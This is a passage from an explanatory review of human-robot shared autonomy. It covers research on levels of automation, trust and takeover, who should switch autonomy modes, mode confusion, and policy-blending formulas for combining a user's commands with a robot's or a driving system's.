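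Later experiments broadly support her. A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments in which people worked with at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more at a given stage of a task, or when it also takes on later stages. For example, an alarm that identifies the problem has a higher degree of automation than one that signals only that something is wrong, and one that also recommends a response has a higher degree still (*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 2012).

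The researchers summarised each relationship with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of 1 means the outcome always rises with more automation, −1 means it always falls, and 0 means it shows no consistent trend.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the operator had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
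| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it stopped working. These figures measure how consistent the pattern is, not how large the differences are, so a takeover that is half a second slower can produce the same tau as one that is a minute slower.

The pattern was also far from universal. Four of the nine experiments on takeover found no harm from more automation, and two of the 12 on workload found that more automation made the job feel harder. Results for cars are also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found poor levels of mental workload in drivers using partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

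The most influential result comes from six of the 18 experiments, which compared machines that only supply information with machines that choose what to do. In these six, the average tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a takeover. The researchers therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a bad takeover would be a serious problem.

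The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a takeover, and the same three researchers ran both. One of the two experiments is reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Two of the three researchers also worked on the meta-analysis.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) provides some independent support for the advice. It describes a flying task in which a computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they controlled the release of the weapon than when the computer did that too.

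The experiment closest to robotics is probably one by Li, Wickens and colleagues, in which people controlled a simulated robot arm. Its tau in the meta-analysis was 1 for normal performance and −1 for both workload and situation awareness. Operators of the more automated arm performed better with less effort, but were less aware of what was happening.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels of automation can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable, so researchers should study complex systems directly and base design principles on what they find. This is a serious objection, because most of the 18 experiments used students doing simulated tasks. The general direction of the trade-off is probably right, but a designer can't use the experiments' averages to predict how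 well a particular user will take over from a particular robot.

The level of autonomy may also affect how responsible people feel. Beer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a robot as more autonomous blamed themselves less for errors in a joint assembly task. In another experiment, operators who had to justify their performance caught more of the automation's mistakes. Making it clear who is accountable for the result may therefore restore some of the attention people stop paying when autonomy is higher.

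How much a loss of skill matters depends on how often people have to take over. Suppose the parcel arm handles all the rigid boxes but is out of order one day in 50. After months without practice, the operator sorts 90% of boxes correctly on those days instead of 98%, which costs an extra 8 cents per box. Averaged over the 50 days, that is only 0.16 cents per box, so the company should still let the arm sort them. A day of practice in every 50 would cost slightly less, about 0.12 cents per box, so it would be worthwhile if it preserved the operator's skill. The calculation would be very different for a driver who had two seconds to avoid a crash.

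### A procedure for choosing a starting level

A designer could choose the level in six steps.

1. Describe one task in one setting, and estimate the failure rate there. In a review of mobile robot failures that Beer and colleagues cite, robots in the field failed about ten times as often as research robots.
2. Decide separately who should sense, decide and act. Interdependence analysis can rule out arrangements in which neither the person nor the robot is able to do a necessary part.
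3. Estimate the expected cost of each remaining level, including the effort it demands from the user.
4. Ask what would happen if the robot failed without warning. If the user would have time to take over, leave them enough of the deciding to keep track of the task. If they would not have time, the robot must be able to stop safely by itself or stay out of that situation.
5. If users are likely to reject a robot that does the job well, offer a small adjustment that takes little effort. Allow large adjustments only where users know things that the robot does not.
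6. If the user bears the costs, let them try a slightly higher and a slightly lower level, and then choose.

For the padded envelopes, the third step might compare supervision, which has an expected cost of 2.16 cents per envelope, with decision support. Under decision support, the arm shows which chute it has chosen and waits for the operator to press a button. If this raises the cost of attention from 1 cent to 1.5 cents but lets the operator catch 95% of mistakes instead of 80%, the expected cost falls to 1.94 cents, making decision support slightly better. For the rigid boxes, decision support would cost 1.51 cents per box, compared with 0.10 cents for leaving the arm alone.

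The advantage for envelopes lasts only as long as the operator reads the screen before pressing the button. An operator who has approved thousands of correct choices may start to press it automatically. If they then catch only 20% of mistakes, the cost rises to 5.54 cents, compared with 5 cents for letting the arm work alone. The designer should check after a few weeks whether operators still catch mistakes, and be ready to change the level.

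## Deciding who changes the level of autonomy

The best level can also change within minutes. A parcel-handling arm that needs only supervision in the morning may need its operator to take over once dust settles on the camera, and a rescue robot that crosses open ground alone may get stuck in rubble. In adjustable autonomy, the user changes the level during operation. In adaptive autonomy, the robot changes it, and in mixed initiative, either can. The terms vary, and *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) calls adjustable designs "human-initiative" and adaptive ones "AI-initiative" or "sliding" autonomy. The choice among the three depends mostly on who is more likely to notice that the current level is wrong.

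### What each design requires

| Design | Who must notice what | How it fails | Who is likely to take the blame for a bad switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable | The user must see that the robot is failing, or that it has recovered | The user switches too early, too late or not at all | The user |
| Adaptive | The robot must estimate its own chance of success and whether the user is ready | The robot hands over to someone unprepared, or takes control from someone who was doing well | The designer who chose the trigger |
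| Mixed initiative | Both of the above, and each must know what the other has just done | They undo each other's switches, or each waits for the other | Disputed |

It is fair to blame the user only if they could tell that a switch was necessary. The driver of the Ford in San Antonio could have taken over at any moment, but no icon in the car showed that the cruise control would not respond to a stationary vehicle. With adaptive autonomy, a company can choose a poor trigger and then blame the user for taking over too slowly. A mixed-initiative robot should record who started each switch and what the screen showed at the time, because disputes over blame can't be settled without that record.

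Many working robots use a limited form of mixed initiative. With *Hector UI* (2025), an interface for rescue and inspection robots, the operator can pause or stop a mission at any time, and the robot may ask the operator to confirm that it has found a victim. But the operator has to halt the mission to change it in a way the robot's current behaviour does not support. *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for coordinating a team of different robots, lets the operator drive a robot directly, give it single tasks or leave it to work through a list of places to investigate. For some tasks, the robot suspends its mission and waits for the operator to choose where to take a measurement. Waiting is a sensible default when standing still is safe, though a busy operator may leave the robot idle for a long time.

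### Leaving the switch to the user

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) tested adjustable autonomy with a real robot on a slalom course. Participants had to finish quickly without hitting anything, pass each gate on the correct side and do other tasks at the same time. They could switch at will between an autonomous mode, in which the robot drove itself, and a shared mode, in which they drove with some collision protection. The workload was high enough that they needed the autonomous mode to finish in time.

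The researchers programmed the robot to take wrong turns at set places, so its reliability dropped early in some runs and in the middle or near the end of others. After each wrong turn, an audio message announced how many there had been and what they had cost. The drops affected participants' trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues later counted the switches in these runs. Participants switched 125 times when reliability dropped early, 181 times when it dropped in the middle and 94 times when it dropped late. Only 39 of the 400 switches were responses to a warning, so participants must have switched mainly for other reasons, such as what they saw the robot doing or how busy they were.

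They were also slower to return to autonomous mode after the robot recovered than they had been to leave it, according to a later summary in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe et al., 2021). Some of that delay is reasonable, because one correct turn is poor evidence of recovery, but the rest is disuse.

Desai and colleagues analysed a range of factors together and found that participants' trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. If this holds elsewhere, a user who clips a gate while steering may trust the robot less even though the robot did nothing wrong. Trust would then be a poor guide to when to switch autonomy levels.

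Kaniarasu and colleagues found that, among participants who had switched after a warning, those who heard more warnings trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in autonomous mode (0.42). The researchers suggest that people facing repeated failures cannot tell the robot's mistakes from their own, and settle for the easier mode. A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that people who leave the robot in charge for longer experience more of its wrong turns, and so hear more warnings.

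Users may also fail to look for mistakes at all. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2013) had 12 people drive a small robot through a maze taped on the floor while it recommended directions that an experimenter secretly chose. The mazes were simple enough to solve without help. Six participants got good directions on their first run and bad ones on their second, and five of the six followed the bad directions into a dead end.

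Other users judge a robot too soon. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants decided how reliable a simulated robot was before they had enough evidence to be confident. A robot arm that handles each parcel correctly 95% of the time will still fail on at least two of its first ten parcels about 9% of the time, so an operator who switches an arm off after two early failures will sometimes switch off a reliable one.

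### Helping the user notice

A better display could address some of these problems. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh et al., 2025) describes a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which participants could drive a robot themselves or let it follow a planned route, while also solving puzzles about rotated shapes. In one of two runs, the screen showed scores from 0 to 1 for signs of human activity, radiation and noise in the robot's laser scanner. The researchers advised participants to take over driving when the situation changed.

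The 14 people whose data the researchers analysed switched sooner with the scores on screen and reported a lower workload. They did not switch significantly more often or find significantly more victims. The faster reactions are encouraging but uncertain, because the system also sounded a warning whenever a score rose, and the sound may have mattered more than the score. The researchers also compared 12 measures without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the reaction-time result nearly 40% of the time.

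Participants with little trust in the robot mostly drove it themselves when they had the scores, but mostly left it in autonomous mode when they did not. Without the scores, they may have relied on a robot they distrusted because they could not see enough to drive. Ruan and colleagues excluded one person who never used the autonomous mode and said she had "zero trust in any robot system". Better information about the situation may do little for a user like her.

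Yanco's *Designing Robots for Humans* reports that in a 2013 follow-up to the slalom experiment, feedback helped users choose modes better but also made them switch modes more often and increased their workload.

### Letting the robot switch too

Chiou and colleagues compared adjustable autonomy with mixed initiative. Twenty people each guided a simulated robot through a disaster scene to a victim and back five times. They could steer with a joypad, or click on a map and let the robot drive to that point. Ten of them did all the switching between these two modes themselves, while software could also switch modes for the other ten.

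The software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed a route planner would expect if nothing were wrong. A large difference suggested that the current mode was working badly. The researchers used records of earlier operators to set when the software should switch modes. During each run, they disrupted the robot's laser scanner for 30 seconds, which made its autonomous driving worse. At another time in the run, they gave the operator shape puzzles for 30 seconds, which made steering by hand worse.

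Speed is a reasonable signal when the only goal is to reach a destination. It could be misleading if an operator stopped on purpose to look under a collapsed desk, because the robot would be as slow as if it were stuck.

Participants rated the robot, themselves and their shared understanding from 1 to 5. Shared understanding meant how well they thought they and the robot read each other's intentions.

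| Rating | Mixed initiative, first run | Mixed initiative, fifth run | User only, first run | User only, fifth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.60 | 4.90 | 4.35 | 4.55 |
| Trust in oneself | 3.75 | 4.50 | 4.15 | 4.70 |
| Shared understanding | 4.15 | 4.80 | 4.25 | 4.70 |

All three increases in trust were statistically significant with mixed initiative, and none was when only the user could switch. This does not show that mixed initiative builds trust faster, because the increases in the other group were only somewhat smaller and, as Chiou and colleagues acknowledge, the study may have had too few participants to detect them. Average trust over the five runs did not differ significantly between the groups. The rise in trust also does not show that trust was well calibrated, since every run contained similar disruptions and the study did not test whether trust would fall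 if the robot got worse.

The results for shared understanding are more useful to a designer. In the mixed-initiative group, people who reported more shared understanding switched the level of autonomy themselves less often (a correlation of −0.66) and finished sooner (−0.72). They may have learned what the software would do and left it to act. Or people whose runs went well may simply have felt that they understood the robot.

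The study also measured locus of control, a personality trait describing how far people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. Among people who did all the switching, those with a more internal locus, meaning a stronger belief in their own influence, trusted the robot less (−0.67). Chiou and colleagues suggest that such people feel solely responsible and are reluctant to hand over control. But participants let the robot drive for 80% of the time when only they could switch and 77% with mixed initiative, and locus of control did not predict the share in either group. All 20 participants had an average or strongly internal locus, so the study did not cover people who attribute most events to luck or to others.

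A mixed-initiative design also needs a way to settle disagreements. *Negotiating Control* (2024) proposes a negotiation module through which the operator and robot agree on a level of autonomy. A simpler option is to let the operator overrule the robot. If the operator reverses the robot's switch to another level, the robot does not try it again for a set period unless a collision is imminent.

### Watching the user instead of the task

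An adaptive robot can also use signals from the user's body to help only when the person is struggling. Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation*, tried this on a computer console without a physical robot. Nineteen people had to track a target with a joystick, reset alarms, keep fuel levels within range and respond to radio calls. The software could take over one of these tasks at a time.

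A rule-based version stepped in when it estimated that the person was overloaded. A second version used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the most reward. It learned from records of earlier sessions, including heart rate, breathing and the state of the tasks. A third, fine-tuned version continued to learn during the session. Each participant worked with the rule-based version and one of the two learned versions. Lower numbers in the table are better.

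| Measure | Rule-based | Learned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error, in pixels | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Alarm failures | 19.5% | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Fuel failures | 5.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Radio failures | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |

No version was best at everything, and simple rules were clearly better for the fuel tanks, which needed steady attention over a long period. The experiment cannot show whether the physiological signals helped, because nobody used a learned version without them. In a separate analysis, Singh and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the information such software used came from the tasks and a quarter from the body. Participants found it difficult to identify what the AI would do next in all three versions, with average difficulty ratings of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5.

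In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used the operator's emotional state to decide when two physical robot arms should help. Software used heart signals, arm movements and video of the face to estimate how likely the operator was to be frustrated, stressed, tired or sad. If this probability stayed above a threshold for one second, and enough time had passed since the last intervention, the robot moved one arm towards an object while the operator kept control of the other.

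Ten people worked without help, ten with help triggered by the geometry of the task, and ten with help triggered by affect. They then reviewed recordings and labelled their own states. "Focused" and "happy", which the researchers counted as productive, made up 57% of the labels without help, 71% with geometry-driven help and 79% with affect-driven help.

The reported improvement of up to 39.7% with affect-driven help is relative to no help. Relative to geometry-driven help, the improvement is about 11%, and negative states were slightly more common with affect-driven help (11% of labels against 9%). On the hardest task, the affect-driven group completed the least, 40% on average, against 57% with geometry-driven help and 53% with no help.

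The trigger is the weakest part because the software identified the operator's state correctly only 26% of the time. Operators were focused most of the time, so a program that always guessed "focused" would probably have done better. Participants in the affect group may have benefited from getting help at certain moments, but it is hard to attribute that benefit to the software's reading of their emotions. A fourth group that got help at random times would have shown whether the reading mattered.

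### Switching at two thresholds

Any robot that changes levels automatically can switch back and forth when its estimate hovers around the threshold. Using two thresholds prevents most of this. Suppose the parcel arm estimates its chance of success at regular intervals. With a single threshold, the arm works under supervision when the estimate is at least 0.80, and the operator sorts by hand when it is lower. With two thresholds, the arm hands over to the operator below 0.80 and resumes only above 0.90.

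| Estimated success | In control with one threshold | In control with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | Arm | Arm |
| 0.79 | Operator (switch 1) | Operator (switch 1) |
| 0.82 | Arm (switch 2) | Operator |
| 0.78 | Operator (switch 3) | Operator |
| 0.83 | Arm (switch 4) | Operator |
| 0.91 | Arm | Arm (switch 2) |

The single threshold produces four switches, compared with two for the pair. With the pair, however, the operator sorts by hand at estimates of 0.82 and 0.83, which costs 6 cents per parcel. By the earlier formulas, supervising the arm would cost 5.18 and 4.94 cents. If each estimate covers one parcel, the second threshold adds 1.88 cents in total and saves two switches, so it is worth using if a switch costs more than 0.94 cents. If each estimate covers 20 parcels, a switch would have to cost more than about 19 cents. Designers should therefore leave a wide gap between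 the thresholds when switching is disruptive, and a narrow one when it is easy or when each estimate applies for a long time.

The arm also needs a way to detect when its performance has recovered. If it estimates its performance only from its own recent attempts, the estimate will stop changing when the operator takes over, and the arm will never resume. The arm could keep choosing a chute for each parcel without moving, and compare its choice with the operator's. That would test its recognition of parcels but not its grip.

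A delay can serve a similar purpose. The affect-driven robot arms intervened only after a second of evidence and a minimum interval since the last intervention, so that a brief fluctuation in the estimate would not cause a switch. But a second is too long to wait when a collision is close. The robot should then stop at once and determine afterwards who is in control.

### Mode confusion

Even a well-timed switch can cause problems if the user doesn't notice it. Mode confusion occurs when a user is wrong about who is in control, or about what the robot will do in its current mode. An operator who wrongly believes the arm is still sorting may let parcels pile up, and a driver who wrongly believes the car is still steering may not take over. A user who wrongly believes they are in control may fight the robot's movements.

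Liang and colleagues saw this friction in their experiment. When the robot began to help, a message appeared on screen and the operator's handle started to move by itself. Participants were concentrating so hard on the camera view that they missed the messages, and minor conflicts over control followed. On the first task, both groups with help also rated their mental workload higher (5.9 and 6.2 out of 10) than the group without it (4.3). The researchers attribute this to the effort of getting used to the help and to friction when people did not notice that control had shifted. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not vary how noticeable the shifts were, so they could not separate the two causes.

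Chiou and colleagues took more precautions, marking every switch with the alarm that aircraft use when the autopilot disconnects, a synthetic voice that named the new mode, and a notice on the screen. However, a long alert can cause delays. Some participants in Ruan and colleagues' study waited for a three-second warning sound to finish before they switched, and the researchers suggest making the joystick vibrate instead.

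Several design rules follow from these cases and from the nature of the mistake:

- Signal each change through at least two senses, and put one of the signals where the user is already looking or holding something. Accept the user's commands while the signal is still playing.
- Show who is in control for as long as the mode lasts, because a user who missed the announcement needs another way to find out.
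- Before handing over, have the robot check that the user has taken control, and make it stop safely if they do not respond. When the user takes control from the robot, the change should happen at once, without a confirmation step.
- Keep the meaning of each button or lever the same in every mode. If pushing a lever forward moves the arm in one mode and opens its gripper in another, a confused user may drop something.
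- Avoid mode changes that happen as a side effect of another action, as when a Mach-E driver who accelerates past 80 mph also leaves hands-free mode.

Checking that the user has taken over works only if the robot can stay in control while it waits. A car at 75 mph travels about 67 metres during a two-second wait, so it must detect the problem farther ahead than that to leave the driver room to act. If it can't, asking the driver to take over is not safe, and the car needs to slow down or stay off that road.

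## Combining the user's commands with the robot's

A switch gives control of a motion to either the user or the robot. In shared control, both steer the same motion at once, so the user can't miss a handover, though it can be harder to tell who caused a movement. Designers usually share control because the user's controls are too crude for the job. A joystick moves in two or three directions, while a robot arm's hand can move in three and also tilt and turn. The robot can supply the missing precision if it can work out what the user wants.

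Most systems repeat three steps many times a second:

1. Infer the user's goal, such as which cup they are reaching for.
2. Compute the command that would take the robot to that goal.
3. Combine this command with the user's.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, called this policy blending and wrote the combination as a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_robot

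Here α is the robot's share of the combined command. At 0 the user is teleoperating, and at 1 the robot moves by itself. Suppose the user pushes the arm straight forward at 10 cm per second, while the robot would move it 8 cm forward and 6 cm left each second to reach a cup. With α at 0.25, the arm moves 9.5 cm forward and 1.5 cm left each second. With α at 0.75, it moves 8.5 cm forward and 4.5 cm left.

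Many older kinds of assistance fit the same formula. A force field that pushes an arm away from obstacles is a blend with a constant α, and a robot that completes a grasp once the hand is close enough is one where α jumps from 0 to 1.

### Inferring the goal

The simplest guess is that the user wants the nearest object, but this ignores where the hand came from. Dragan and Srinivasa's alternative asks how far the user has strayed from the best path to each object:

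P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−detour)

The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of finishing from here, minus the lowest cost of going directly from the start. In this example, the cost depends only on distance:

| | Cup | Kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the start | 50 cm | 40 cm |
| Path so far | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| Still to go | 31 cm | 30 cm |
| Detour | 1 cm | 10 cm |

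Someone who wanted the kettle probably wouldn't have gone this way, even though the kettle is slightly nearer than the cup. If each extra centimetre adds 0.2 to the cost and both objects were equally likely at the start, the weights are e^(−0.2), or 0.82, for the cup and e^(−2), or 0.14, for the kettle. The probability that the user wants the cup is therefore about 86%.

Dragan and Srinivasa tried both rules on the recorded movements of eight people, and the path-based rule picked the right object much more of the time. The people were always reaching for the farther of two objects, which is the worst case for the nearest-object rule. The researchers estimated that a fairer mix of near and far targets would raise that rule's success rate by almost 50 percentage points, but that it would still do worse than the path-based rule.

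The path-based rule has its own weaknesses. If two objects are in line with the hand, they stay equally likely until the hand reaches the nearer one, and a small wobble favours the farther one. People also don't always take short paths. Some participants moved one joint of the arm at a time.

The robot's help can also distort its inference about the user's goal. If the robot moves towards the kettle and then counts that movement as evidence that the user wants the kettle, it will become more confident in its guess. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, avoided this by calculating the probability of each goal from the user's inputs alone.

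### How much weight to give the robot

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. One simple measure of confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a distance beyond which the robot has no confidence. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 when the hand is 30 cm away and 0.75 when it is 10 cm away.

They then compared two ways of turning confidence into α. The timid version raised α gradually and never took full control, while the aggressive version took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Eight students guided a robot arm by moving their own arms in front of a tracking camera. The researchers varied how hard the object was to reach and whether the robot's initial prediction was right.

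When the robot was right and the task was hard, every participant finished faster with aggressive help. When it was right and the task was easy, aggressive and timid help took about the same time, and opinions were split. When the robot was wrong, timid help was faster. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether users prefer autonomy, since some had used hard tasks and others easy ones.

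Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive help would save time overall only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. This implies that aggressive help added about five times as much time when the robot was wrong as it saved when the robot was right. The threshold is based on eight people, and the errors were mild because the robot corrected its prediction once the user got close enough to the right object. A robot that was slower to correct its prediction would have to be right more often to save time overall.

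A journal version of the work, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concluded that α should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user, and even on who the user is. A fixed threshold that suits a novice may annoy an expert.

### Helping before the goal is known

A robot that waits until it is confident gives no help at the start, and on a cluttered table it may never be confident. Javdani and colleagues therefore designed a system that acts on the whole probability distribution over goals. For each possible move a, it calculates:

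Expected cost of a = Σ P(goal) × (cost of making move a and then finishing at that goal)

It then favours moves with a low expected cost. Suppose the cup and the kettle are both 40 cm ahead of the hand, the cup 15 cm to the left and the kettle 15 cm to the right. Taking the cost as the distance that remains, in centimetres, three possible moves compare as follows:

| Move | To the cup | To the kettle | Expected, if equally likely | Expected, if the cup is 86% likely |
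|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 42.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 10 cm straight ahead | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| 10 cm towards the cup | 32.7 | 35.8 | 34.3 | 33.2 |

When the robot has no information about which object the user wants, it can still help by moving straight ahead. In this example, it turns towards the cup only once the probability that the user wants the cup exceeds about 73%. The real system also penalizes departures from the user's command.

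An exact solution would have to plan for everything the robot might learn later, which takes too much computation. Javdani and colleagues used a shortcut called hindsight optimisation, which assumes that the user's goal will become known right after the next move. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues thought this was an advantage because users would probably find such moves frustrating.

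Ten people with experience in robotics used this system and a conventional blend to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. They were faster with the new system and used the joysticks less. But they tended to prefer the blend, with an average answer of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer the blend) to 7 (prefer the new system). The preference was not statistically significant, though it surprised the researchers, who had expected people to like the faster system. Participants felt more in control with the blend. One became faster with practice but still disliked the sense that the arm had a mind of its own.

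The speed advantage is hard to interpret. The blend used the distance-based measure of confidence, so it gave no help until the hand was near an object, while the new system helped from the start. Some of the difference may have come from this earlier help, and a blend with a better measure of confidence could also help earlier.

Participants also used the help differently. Some who liked the new system let it do most of the steering and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred the blend often steered against it. The model assumed that users would steer as if they had no help, which neither group did.

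### Correcting a pretrained model

Newer robots can get their commands from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models can perform many tasks but often fail when objects are somewhere unexpected. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets users correct one such model, π0.5, without retraining it. The model proposes a movement, the user pushes a joystick if the movement looks wrong, and a simple rule sets α. The system does not infer a goal from the user's movements.

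They compared three rules. All of them leave the model in full control (α = 1) when the user is not pushing.

- Takeover sets α to 0 whenever the user pushes, so the model has no influence on the motion.
- Fixed blending sets α to 0.5 whenever the user pushes.
- Agreement-based blending raises α when the user and the model are moving in similar directions and lowers it when they are not.

The gripper needed a separate rule because averaging "open" and "closed" does not give a useful command. When a user opened or closed it, the model could not immediately reverse the choice.

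Fourteen people without disabilities tried two simulated tasks, putting cups on plates and objects in drawers. These tasks came from a benchmark that alters familiar tasks, for example by moving objects or changing the instruction, so that they differ from what the model was trained on. Thirteen of the participants also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching through a webcam. Each person tried every task three times with each method.

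| Measure | Model alone | Teleoperation | Takeover | Fixed blending | Agreement-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Time user was steering, simulation | 0% | 100% | 32.2% | 46.5% | 42.9% |
| Time user was steering, real arm | 0% | 100% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX), simulation | – | 49.0 | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
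| Workload (NASA-TLX), real arm | – | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

On the real arm, all three combined methods did significantly better than either the model or the person alone, which combinations of people and AI often fail to do. It probably helped that the users and the model had different weaknesses. The users could see which cup to pick up but found precise movements hard through a webcam, while the model could move precisely but often went to the wrong place.

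In simulation, only agreement-based blending had a significantly higher success rate than teleoperation. Zhou and colleagues report that workload in simulation fell by an average of 20.8% across three methods, but two of them cut it by about a third and the other, fixed blending, did not reduce it.

The benefit depends on how good the user and the model already are. On ten perturbed simulated tasks, an expert user succeeded 98.8% of the time by teleoperation and 92.6% to 97.4% with the combined methods. The expert was faster with the combined methods, however, taking 11 to 13 seconds per successful attempt instead of 46. On another benchmark, the model alone completed 91.3% of the steps it attempted, and agreement-based blending raised this only to 94.9%.

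An experienced robot user with quadriplegia ranked teleoperation first and, on the real arm, found it less work than any of the combined methods. He may have been very good at teleoperation or valued control for its own sake.

Users steered the real arm about 45% of the time. It is hard to tell from an intervention rate when users stepped in, but the high success rates suggest that they often did so when the model was about to fail.

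### Letting agreement set the weight

The agreement-based rule measures the angle θ between the user's command and the model's, and sets:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

| Angle between the commands | cos θ | Robot's share (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (same direction) | 1 | 0.998 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.994 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.953 |
| 90° (right angles) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.047 |
| 180° (opposite) | −1 | 0.002 |

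The model has almost all the control when the user roughly agrees with it and almost none when the user pushes against it. This suits large corrections better than small ones. If the user pushes 30 degrees to the left of the model's path, at the same speed, the arm turns by less than a fifth of a degree. Users have to exaggerate slight corrections, which they may learn to do but would not expect.

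Fixed blending can stop the arm when the user's and robot's commands oppose each other. If the user commands 10 cm per second to the left and the model commands 10 cm per second to the right, the blended command is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0, and the arm stops. More generally, if the robot's command is k times as strong as the user's and points the opposite way, the arm stalls when α = 1/(k + 1). In the first example, the agreement-based rule would move the arm left at about 9.95 cm per second.

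Zhou and colleagues think this is probably why fixed blending did so badly in simulation, where one of the two tasks required users to keep moving against the model's commands. Pushing harder helps, but only until the joystick reaches its limit. If the user's command is twice as strong as the model's and in the opposite direction, the arm moves the way the user wants, but at a quarter of the speed they asked for.

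Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a blend cannot trap the arm permanently unless the robot opposes every possible command with exactly the weight needed to cancel it. A user whose arm has stalled can usually free it by pushing sideways. But the proof does not limit how long this takes, and the simulated tasks had a 30-second limit.

### Sharing a steering wheel

A car can combine the driver's command with the automation's as forces on the steering wheel. With cooperative steering, the automation keeps centring the car while the driver steers within the lane. The alternative is traded control, in which the driver and the automation take turns.

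The IIHS owner survey described earlier offers some evidence about how this choice affects reliance. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compared owners of Ford and Nissan vehicles, which had cooperative steering, with owners of Tesla and General Motors (GM) vehicles, whose lane centring switched off when the driver steered. The owners watched videos of three highway scenes and said what they would do with the system on.

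| Scene | Cooperative owners' likelihood of keeping both hands off the wheel, relative to the others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 3% lower (not significant) | 34% lower to 41% higher |
| Passing a pickup and trailer that are touching the lane line | 40% lower | 9% to 61% lower |
| Passing the same pickup after it has been weaving | 48% lower | 22% to 67% lower |

These are relative differences between small numbers. In the weaving scene, 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of GM owners said they would keep both hands off the wheel, compared with 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners. Most people in every group said they would use two hands.

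The survey recorded only intentions and covered just two brands on each side, although the researchers adjusted for how often owners usually drove hands-free. It is somewhat reassuring that the pattern holds both between the two systems that allow hands-free driving (Ford and GM) and between the two that do not (Nissan and Tesla).

Most owners in all four groups thought their lane centring stayed on while they steered, but Tesla's and GM's does not. If cooperative steering does make drivers readier to act, it probably works through habit rather than understanding. The mistake could also be dangerous. According to the IIHS, a Tesla driver who steers around something has to switch lane centring back on, and a driver who doesn't know this may let go of the wheel while lane centring is off.

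Behavioural evidence is more limited. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises simulator experiments in which drivers collided less often with shared steering than when driving manually. In one emergency that left them 1.4 seconds to react, they collided 15.2% of the time instead of 21.2%. But that experiment dates from 2011 and compared shared steering with no automation, so it doesn't help a carmaker choose between shared and traded control.

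*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) used both designs in a driving simulator. Twenty-four drivers repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road while the automation held their speed at 50 km/h. With shared control, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel together. With traded control, the automation yielded completely when the driver applied a small force, and began to take back control a second after the force stopped. On every automated run, the automation failed without warning to detect a motorcyclist, and the car would have hit the motorcyclist if the driver had not steered away.

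Drivers felt less understood by the car the more their steering force conflicted with the automation's. They also felt less in control when the wheel resisted them, while gentle guidance in the direction they wanted to go had a positive effect.

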